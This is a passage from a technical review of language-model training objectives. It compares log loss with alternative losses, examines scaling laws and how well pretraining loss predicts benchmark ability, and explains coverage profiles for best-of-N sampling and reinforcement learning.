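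The settings were again those for log loss, which put the alternatives at a disadvantage, but they still did better. Label smoothing is a more serious caveat. This common variant of log loss changes the training target by moving a little probability from the correct token to all the others. On ten smaller translation datasets, switching from plain log loss to the spherical score raised average BLEU from 32.8 to 33.8. Log loss with label smoothing reached 33.9, and switching from that to either alternative lowered BLEU slightly. The Brier and spherical scores did better, at about 34.5, only after Shao and colleagues built a similar kind of smoothing into them.

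During fine-tuning on English–German, BLEU rose but the log score on the same test set fell markedly, which means the model translated better even as it got worse at predicting the reference translations. One likely reason is that the Brier and spherical scores, unlike log loss, barely increase the penalty when an unlikely token becomes even less likely. A translation program that searches for a high-probability sentence almost never uses such tokens.

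### Cross-entropy as a reward

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the loss during pretraining itself. They started by rewriting log loss in the terms of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the average reward for its choices. If a model chooses token a with probability q(a) and receives a reward r(a), the gradient of its expected reward is

Σ q(a) r(a) ∇ln q(a).

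Now let the reward be 1/q(x) for the correct token x and zero for every other token, and treat it as a fixed number when taking the gradient. Only one term of the sum is left, and the q(x) in front cancels the reward:

q(x) · (1/q(x)) · ∇ln q(x) = ∇ln q(x).

This is the gradient of log loss with the sign reversed. Log loss therefore trains a model as if it chose one token and, if correct, received a reward equal to one divided by that token's probability. The reward would be 2 for a token with a probability of one half and 100 for one with a probability of 1%. The larger reward makes up for how rarely the model would choose the unlikely token. If every correct token earned a reward of 1, training would maximise the probability of the correct token instead of its logarithm. The equivalence is exact, but the training program never draws a token or observes any consequences of choosing it.

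Once log loss is in this form, other rewards are easy to try. Wu and colleagues replaced 1/q with

(1/q)^((1 − q)^β).

Setting β to zero gives log loss. A negative β raises the reward and concentrates probability on the correct token, while a positive β lowers the reward and leaves the distribution flatter. Wu and colleagues tested β values of −0.25 and 0.5, both mild changes from log loss. The first multiplies a token's gradient by at most 1.14, and the second by at least 0.81. If one token has a true probability of 60% and the rest is spread over many rare tokens, a perfectly trained model would give that token about 63% with β at −0.25. In another variant, they kept β at zero and gave a small negative reward to every token outside the model's 100 most likely.

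They trained models of five sizes on 500 billion tokens each. Perplexity was similar under all the rewards, as one might expect from such small changes. Three of the models were then trained on another 100 billion tokens, with more reasoning material, and given 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after this training.

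| Model size | Log loss | β = −0.25 (more concentrated) | β = 0.5 (flatter) | Penalty outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.5% | 21.3% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| 10 billion | 14.4% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 20 billion | 34.8% | 36.1% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

(The 10- and 20-billion-parameter models use only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters per token, so the smallest model is not the weakest.)

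Wu and colleagues found that models pretrained with the flatter setting quickly lost their variety once reinforcement learning began, and that their answers became much shorter. Many researchers had expected flatter distributions to help reinforcement learning, because a model has to try different solutions to find good ones. The two settings that favour likely tokens beat log loss at all three sizes. But the gains are one or two percentage points, Wu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, and the flatter setting did just as well on the 4-billion-parameter model. It also did slightly better than the concentrated one on the largest model when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right (68.0% against 67.5%). These results are decent evidence that log loss is not exactly the best pretraining objective for later reinforcement learning, but weak evidence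 about what would be better.

### Models that predict many tokens at once

Instead of writing from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with a text in which every token is hidden and fills in several positions at each step. The usual training loss is still the log loss on each hidden token, but the chain rule no longer links these predictions, because a model that fills two positions in the same step predicts each token without conditioning on the other.

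*Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin, 2026) illustrates the problem with two-word phrases. Suppose the right completions are "I am" with probability 0.4, and "he is" and "she is" with probability 0.3 each. Log loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies at each position, which are 0.4 for "I", 0.3 for "he" and 0.3 for "she" in the first, and 0.4 for "am" and 0.6 for "is" in the second. If the model draws the two words independently, it produces "I is", "he am" or "she am" 48% of the time.

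Their alternative scores all the hidden tokens together. If P is the product of the probabilities given to the correct tokens, the alpha loss is

(1 − P^α)/α.

This loss becomes the ordinary log loss as α approaches zero. For larger α, it has an upper limit of 1/α and no longer splits into a separate loss for each token, so a model can lower its loss by choosing tokens that fit together. In the example, with α at one half, the best model picks "he" or "she" at random and always follows it with "is". All its phrases are grammatical, but it never produces "I am", the most common phrase.

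Gushchin and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. They started from a checkpoint trained with a weak form of the alpha loss and continued training with several strengths. When the model had to write each solution in four steps, training with a strong form let it solve 34.6% of the test problems, compared with 8.1% for the weak form and 19.9% for the best version that scored tokens separately. With sixteen steps, the strong and weak forms both reached 40.6%, and an intermediate form did best, with 49.2%. With more steps, the model makes fewer guesses at once, so a loss that makes simultaneous guesses consistent helps less.

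The strong form is unsuitable for training from scratch. It multiplies each example's log-loss gradient by the typical probability the model gives a correct token, raised to the 16th power. That factor is about 0.19 if the typical probability is 0.9, but 10⁻¹⁶ if it is 0.1, so a new model would learn almost nothing. Gushchin and colleagues therefore start from a pretrained model.

Flow language models represent each token as a list of numbers. They start with random noise and gradually move it towards the lists of real tokens, computing the direction of each step from a probability-weighted average of the token lists. Squared error in the probabilities, known as the Brier score, is a natural choice of loss because it limits the squared error in the movement. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) took a model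 pretrained with log loss and continued training it with either the Brier score or log loss, for the same number of tokens.

Jiang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2, an older language model. It was 34.9 with the Brier score and about 53 with log loss (lower is better). This measure favors text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, which can include repetitive text, so they also measured repetition and variety. On real text, however, the models that continued with log loss had the best likelihood-based perplexity, 38.4 against 41.6 for the Brier score. That measure rewards a model for giving some probability to everything that people write.

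### Why the starting point matters

Log loss did best in Shao and colleagues' training from scratch, and the other losses did best on models that already had some training. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, with experiments on fine-tuning in seven subject areas. It applies the alpha formula to single tokens. If the correct token has probability p, the loss's derivative with respect to its logit has size p^α(1 − p). For log loss, where α is 0, this is 1 − p. When α is 1, the loss is 1 − p and the size of the derivative is p(1 − p).

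| Probability of the correct token | Derivative, log loss | Derivative, loss of 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Log loss gives the most weight to the tokens the model rated least likely. This helps a model that is still weak at the task, but it can harm one that is already good at it if the unlikely tokens are mostly quirks of whoever wrote the example. Li and colleagues tested this with mathematics solutions, to which the base models already gave high probabilities (0.81 per token on average for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B). That model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 20.2% before fine-tuning, 22.7% after fine-tuning with log loss, and 36.5% with a loss of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Keeping log loss but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%, which shows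 that the unlikely tokens were the problem.

The two losses tied on medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5. Log loss was clearly better on puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Such puzzles had rarely appeared in the models' earlier training, and the average probability on them was about 0.01.

A network at the start of pretraining is like the puzzle solver on every subject, so Li and colleagues' results give a reason to expect log loss to do well at that stage. There is little direct evidence. Shao and colleagues trained small models with settings that favoured log loss, and only fine-tuned the LLaMA models because pretraining would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues worked at a larger scale but used losses close to log loss. None of these experiments pretrained a large general-purpose next-token model with a very different loss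 and settings tuned for it, so they leave open whether log loss is necessary for pretraining or only a good choice that the rest of the training setup now fits.

In later training, log loss is often not the best choice if the model has already learned the subject and users will judge it by a single answer. The replacements have drawbacks, though. A model trained to minimise 1 − p does best by putting all its probability on the likeliest answer, even when that answer is uncertain. Shao and colleagues' translation models became worse at predicting real translations. Developers who need a model's probabilities to match real frequencies still have a reason to fine-tune with log loss.

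## How far a lower loss means more ability

Developers use log loss both to plan and to carry out pretraining runs. They fit a formula to the losses of small models, use it to choose the size of a large one, and usually count a lower loss as progress. The formula predicts loss fairly well, but it does not include performance on downstream tasks such as exam questions or mathematics problems. Researchers have had to test whether models with lower loss also do better on those tasks.

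### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that log loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling of a resource multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters or the text lowers the loss by only a few percent, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The exponent for compute was 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out.

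Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula now in common use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from measured losses. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, which Hoffmann and colleagues take to be the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the network is trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The sum of the last two terms estimates the model's KL divergence from the source.

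The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so D is determined once N is chosen. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) does step by step, gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the two removable terms are also nearly equal at the best allocation, and developers with more compute should increase N and D at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to Kaplan and colleagues' using the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short training runs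 look worse than they needed to be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that later researchers also pointed to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and tuned their small models.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published figure and repeated the fit.

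| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program averaged its errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped too early. Its constants imply that a large model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the ratio they used for Chinchilla.

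Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters. The corrected formula gives these losses in nats per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

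The predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026 nats, or 1.3%. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to mathematics, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher's score. No one could have used the formula to predict whether that gain would be 1, 7 or 20 points.

The formula is limited even as a forecast of loss. It describes Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions for larger runs get worse the further their compute exceeds that of the fitted runs. E is particularly hard to estimate because no run gets close to unlimited parameters and text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to small models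 on another corpus and found a 95% confidence interval for E of 1.0 to 1.6.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, such as calculation. If the model's probability for the correct token in those places rises from 0.01 to 0.9, its loss there falls from 4.61 nats to 0.11. The mean loss over all tokens falls by 4.50/10,000, or 0.00045 nats. By the corrected formula, training Chinchilla on less than 2% more text would have lowered its mean loss by as much. A developer who saw only the mean loss could not tell whether the model had learned to calculate or had become slightly better at everything else.

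The skill barely shows in the average loss, but the model still gets a strong training signal to learn it. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens contains 140 million of these tokens, and while the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.01, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.99, almost the largest possible in magnitude.

Test scores can also jump while the loss changes smoothly. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is e^−ℓ, where ℓ is its total loss on that answer. For an answer of 50 tokens, an average loss of 0.1 nats per token gives a probability of 0.7%, and an average of 0.01 gives 61%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) starts from this equation and gives two reasons why ℓ need not follow the pretraining loss. The pretraining loss averages over documents that differ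 widely in difficulty, and the question may be unlike anything in the training text.

### Models with equal losses

Du and colleagues nevertheless found a close relationship between pretraining loss and test scores. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. For each set, scores plotted against loss fell on one curve for all three models, so a small model that had trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, followed the same curves.

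Scores on trivia questions, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning rose steadily as the loss fell, with rank correlations mostly stronger than −0.97. Scores on four other tests (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, rather than question format, since one of the easier reading tests is multiple-choice like MMLU and its scores rose steadily.

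Some researchers had argued that such sudden improvements come from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Du and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct choice on MMLU and C-Eval. This probability also started to rise only near the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these experiments, because a different corpus or tokenizer would change all the losses.

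*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) reported that benchmark scores rise roughly in a straight line as models compress text better. However, any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and the relationship can't stay linear throughout because scores start at chance and cannot exceed 100%.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* extends the comparison to models that see the same text more than once. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on repeated text, and on fresh text mixed with paraphrases of it. To predict the loss, they replaced D in the formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each relative to a fresh token, between 0 and 1. Extra passes lowered the loss by less and less. But when they plotted the average score on five tests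 against loss, the runs with repetition and those with paraphrases fell on a single curve. They conclude that loss predicts ability whatever the training settings, but their experiments used only one corpus and one family of small models, which is too little evidence for so general a claim.

Averages over several tests also hide a lot of noise. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model on the same small corpus. All seven alternatives to ordinary training gave a lower loss and a higher average accuracy, but the model with the lowest loss (3.792) came second in accuracy, and the most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss (3.870). *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that test results broadly agreed with the loss but varied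 much more from one checkpoint to the next. Measuring the loss on the correct answers gave smoother trends than counting right answers.

### Changing the training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which choices affect the relationship. They compared a model's loss on ordinary text, L_x, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y. A curve of the form

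L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

fitted the results well. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given corpus could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve.

Training on a different corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually moved it a little, and changing the size of the network or the optimiser's settings made almost no difference. Even switching from a Transformer to Mamba, which processes text quite differently, had little effect. So two models trained on the same text to the same loss should have similar losses on the answers to these tests.

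A low loss on the correct answer does not guarantee a correct choice. In a multiple-choice test, a model can raise the probability of both the right answer and an attractive wrong one. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve closely, but the model never did better than chance.

### Where loss is a poor guide

Developers would like to extrapolate test scores from small models to large ones, as they do with loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. Using results for 46 tasks from an earlier study, they tested whether scores varied linearly with a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. This held for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too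 much to fit, or showed no trend.

The relation between loss and test results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. When they used held-out text from C4, models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, lay on the same curve for a test of everyday reasoning. When they used computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better on that test at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which corpus looked better.

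Some of the irregular results came from how the researchers set up the tests. One set of commonsense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an uneven one in another that offered fewer answer choices. Another test seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too close together. So the 39% figure applies to one collection of models and tests, and other collections could give quite different figures. Still, it shows that a developer cannot assume a simple trend without checking.

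The link between lower loss and more ability fails more clearly for reading long documents. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. They varied only details that differ among well-known open models, such as how many earlier tokens some layers can use. They then gave each model the same further training on passages of about 64,000 tokens. On a test with inputs of 32,000 tokens, the models' scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

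Bertsch and colleagues tried several ways of predicting these scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each measure accounts for.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-passage training | 0.06 |
| Average over 16 short tests | 0.17 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best of 11 samples | 0.39 |
| Number of unfavourable design choices, from 0 to 4 | 0.67 |

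Only one of the design choices, a way of rescaling numbers inside the network, did much harm alone, but combinations of three or more could be very damaging. Even after training on 50 billion tokens of long passages, the worst design scored lower than the design of Meta's Llama 3 did after 1 billion.

Outside human language, a model's loss can fall while its results get worse. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in hidden tokens in molecules written as strings of symbols, then used them to predict 36 properties, such as whether a molecule acts against HIV. Larger models generally had both lower losses and better predictions. But over four passes through the data, the loss kept falling, while the predictions were best before the end of the first pass. When the researchers froze the network and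 trained only a simple final layer, lower loss went with worse predictions for 26 of the 36 properties.

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports the same pattern for models of electrical brain signals. One model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 while its average score after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that the language model with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best after fine-tuning.

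### Looking at individual tokens

Two models can have the same average loss but different losses on individual tokens. A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average loss as one that gives them 1 and 0.25, but only the second gives either token a probability of 1. If averaging hides information about ability, a forecast of ability that uses the separate token losses should be more accurate than one that uses only the average.

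Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a language model's test accuracy. The network receives the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run and the model's probability for each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve from average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the actual losses from later in the run.

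Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the network with less information. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Test | Logistic curve | Early accuracies only | With average probability | With individual probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
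| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Most of the improvement over the logistic curve comes from using the early accuracies. The individual probabilities improved the forecasts on all four tests, though only slightly on the exam questions, while the average probability made them worse on two. This is good evidence that averaging discards useful information, though only a little for some tests. The method also needs test results from a model already in training, so it cannot forecast from loss alone.

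### What the studies held constant

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that models with equal losses have equal scores. The second is that scores follow a simple curve that a developer can extend to lower losses. Du and colleagues' results for MMLU support the first claim and contradict the second. Every model with a loss above 2.2 scored at chance, whatever its size, so a developer could not have used those scores to predict what would happen below 2.2. Lourie, Hu and Cho mostly tested the second claim. They accept that models with the same loss tend to perform alike, which can be true even when scores on a task jump suddenly, because the jump can occur at the same loss for every model.

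The first claim holds best when models differ only in size and in how long they have trained. Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture the same, and Qin and colleagues varied little except size and how often the text was repeated or reworded. Models then probably learn much the same things in much the same order, so the average loss shows how far each has got. A model trained on a different corpus may reach the same average loss after learning less mathematics and more about sport, which would explain why Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves moved when they changed the training text.

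The findings on architecture are harder to reconcile, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it hardly mattered and Bertsch and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models on short questions. Bertsch and colleagues used inputs of 32,000 tokens, after pretraining on passages of at most 8,192, so the pretraining loss could not reflect any benefit from text further back than that. Their 26 models also had very similar losses, and a predictor that barely varies can be expected to give a low R². Loss would probably have accounted for more of the variation if they had included much smaller models. The result still matters in practice, because developers often choose between designs whose losses are close.

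How much a lower loss helps also depends on the type of task. In a language test, both the question and the answer are text of the kind the model learned to predict. A molecule's toxicity or solubility is not a token in the string that describes it, so a chemical model can get better at filling in symbols without representing the property in a form that a simple classifier can use. Sagawa and Kojima's results are therefore weak evidence about language models answering questions in words, but they rule out the claim that lower log loss always improves performance.

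When a developer changes a model's size but keeps the training text and design the same, the loss is a good guide to average performance on short tests. It is much less reliable for choosing between corpora or for judging an ability that predicting the pretraining text cannot exercise. In those cases, testing the model directly is safer than inferring its performance from the loss.

### Which loss is low enough?

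Even if log loss reliably predicted test scores, nobody could yet say what loss a model would need to do innovative neuroscience research, or how a developer could have worked that out before a model reached it. An extremely low loss would require an extreme ability to imitate the patterns in human writing. But a moderate improvement in loss may or may not bring the ability that someone cares about, and the loss alone does not show which.

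One reply is that the loss can be used to rank models even if it doesn't show what they can do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same perplexity. If a new training method takes a month to reach a loss that used to take a year, the developer can expect roughly the abilities of the older model. Bertsch and colleagues' results show that this correspondence can fail for long documents. And if no earlier model has reached the new loss, the developer has no model to compare the new one with. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that abilities are often impossible to predict.

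Another reply is that the same objection applies to other measures of general ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares log loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Indices that combine many benchmarks have a similar problem, because the size of a one-point step depends on the assumptions of the index's statistical model. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer the neuroscience question. It mainly gives a reason not to read much into the size of a change on any of these scales.

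Halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. Forethought calls this very poor scaling, but adds that a model's practical and financial value may grow much faster than its accuracy at prediction. Chinchilla's 7-point gain on MMLU, for a predicted drop in loss of 0.026 nats, fits this possibility, though a test score does not measure economic value.

A developer can get a better measure of a particular ability by measuring loss on text more relevant to it. Qin and colleagues measured loss on correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, where their small models got almost nothing right. This requires someone to have already written the solutions. For research, the nearest equivalent would be papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. But most tokens in such a paper are ordinary scientific prose, and the new idea may affect only a few of them, so a model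 could predict the paper well on average and still give the discovery almost no probability.

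## What pretraining leaves for later training to use

Few people use a base model directly. Developers post-train it first, and they now judge a base model mainly by the final model they can make from it. Much of post-training consists of sampling responses from the model and rewarding the good ones. This works only if the model already gives good responses some probability, which a low average loss does not guarantee.

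### Drawing many answers

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the best. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check, for example by running tests on code. If each response is right with probability s, at least one of N is right with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Researchers average this probability over a set of problems and call it pass@N (or pass@k). A set of 256 responses includes a right one 92% of the time if s is 1%, but 0.03% of the time if s is one in a million.

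Reinforcement learning has the same requirement. When developers use it for mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training raises the probability of the answers with higher rewards. If the model writes eight answers and each has a 0.1% chance of being right, all eight are wrong more than 99% of the time, and when they are, the model learns nothing from them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding models only for producing one specific quotation. Models that had learned the quotation beforehand soon produced it reliably, but the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model never learned to.

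### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned this requirement into a quantity that they could compare with log loss. Let x be a prompt and y a whole response drawn from the data source. The source gives the response probability p(y | x) and the model gives it q(y | x). The coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ],

the share of the source's responses to which the model gives N times less probability than the source does, or worse. Low values are good. If the source gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 200, so the response counts as a failure at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

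N corresponds to a number of attempts, because if the model's probability for a good response is too low by less than a factor of N, drawing N times as many responses roughly makes up for it. More precisely, suppose Cov_M is at most one half when computed with the probabilities of some reference way of answering the prompts in place of p. Best-of-N sampling with N ≥ 2M ln(1/ε) then scores at most Cov_M + ε below that reference. For M = 100 and ε = 1%, that takes about 920 draws.

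Chen and colleagues also proved a converse. For any model and reference, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N. In this task, the only correct responses are those that are at least 2N times as likely under the reference as under the model. N draws from the model then include a correct response at most half as often as a single draw from the reference is correct. This is a worst case, so a model with poor coverage may still do well on tasks where it gives good answers enough probability.

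### Why KL divergence is a loose guide

KL divergence is the average of the model's extra loss on a response, ln(p/q), while the coverage profile is the share of responses on which that extra loss reaches ln N. Those responses contribute at least Cov_N · ln N to the average. The extra loss on the others can be negative, but their total contribution is never below −Cov_N. Hence KL ≥ Cov_N (ln N − 1), or

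Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N greater than e.

A low enough KL divergence therefore guarantees good coverage, but the formula uses the KL divergence of the whole response, which adds up over tokens. If a model's extra loss is 0.05 nats per token, the total for a 10-token answer is 0.5 nats, and the bound is that at most 8.5% of responses fail at N = 1,000. For a 1,000-token solution, the total is 50 nats and the bound is 846%, which is uninformative. Lowering it to 10% would require an N of about 10²¹⁸.

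The bound cannot be much better than this, because models with the same KL divergence can have very different coverage. One model might have an extra loss of about 50 nats on every 1,000-token response, so that the probability it assigns to each is too low by a factor of about 10²¹. Another might have no extra loss on 99% of responses and 5,000 nats on each of the rest. Both average 50 nats, but coverage at N = 1,000 fails on every response for the first model and on 1% of them for the second.

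### What maximum likelihood does for coverage

A two-outcome example shows how a fitted model can have infinite KL divergence but good coverage. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and the training data consist of 500 independent samples. The probability that the event never appears in the data is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. In that case, maximum likelihood assigns it a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. But coverage fails only when the event happens, which is 0.1% of the time, however large N is. If the event appears in the sample, the fitted model gives it a probability of at least 1/500, which is more than its true probability, and coverage at N = 2 does not fail.

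Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to general families of models. With n training responses, the model that maximises likelihood satisfies, up to constant factors and with high probability,

Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) · (fine complexity / n) + coarse complexity / n.

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of representative models needed to approximate every model in the family. The fine version requires a close approximation. The coarse version allows errors as large as a fixed power of N, so it needs fewer representatives as N grows. The full statement also includes small terms for the approximation error and the chance of an unlucky sample. The comparable general bound for KL divergence multiplies the fine term by the logarithm of the largest possible ratio p/q, and this logarithm can grow in proportion to the length of the response. The coverage bound lacks this factor, and its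 first term shrinks as N increases. In this sense, coverage improves faster with more data than cross-entropy does.

The proof depends on the logarithm. Each training response to which a model assigns 1/N of the true probability lowers the model's log likelihood by ln N relative to the true distribution. A model that does this on many responses would have to make up the total on the others, but with enough data no model in the family can exceed the true distribution's log likelihood there by more than a small margin. So a model with poor coverage cannot have the highest likelihood. If the loss had an upper limit, the penalty for assigning a response too little probability would stop growing, and the argument would no longer depend on N.

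The theorem describes the exact maximum of the likelihood, which developers never reach. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent can give coverage that worsens with length, and that rescaling the gradients to a similar size removes the problem. Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, does something similar, but Chen and colleagues call the connection speculative.

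### When KL improves and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues also trained small Transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the graph's connections, a starting point and a target, and the response listed the points along the path. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used one of them. In 90% of graphs, a rule about odd and even numbers determined which path was used, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but this was too hard for these networks.

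As the networks trained on this mixture, KL divergence kept falling. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the networks came to fit the common rule better and the rare one worse. For example, an early model might give each rule's path a probability of 0.4, while a later one might give the common rule's path 0.9 and the rare rule's path 0.1.

| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
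| KL divergence | 0.92 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Finds the data's path in one attempt | 40% | 82% |
| Finds it within ten attempts | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Coverage failures at N = 5 | 0% | 10% |

The later model has the lowest loss possible for a network that cannot distinguish the two kinds of graph. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the family of models includes the true distribution.

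In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the paths and included some graphs that the networks could not learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. The researchers designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the experiments show that KL divergence and coverage do not always change together, but not how often this happens in real pretraining.

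A developer cannot calculate a real model's coverage profile, because nobody knows the true probability of a text. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints with each other instead. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability, and then picks the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method found better checkpoints for repeated sampling than picking the one with the lowest KL divergence.

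The theory's most important assumption is that the data contain good answers. Coverage is relative to the source, so even a model with perfect coverage will rarely solve a problem if correct answers to it are rare in the corpus. If 10% of the source's answers are correct, a coverage failure of 1% at N/10 can become a task failure of about 10% at N. The theory also assumes that the corpus consists of pairs of prompts and responses, and that the kinds of prompts are the same before and after post-training.

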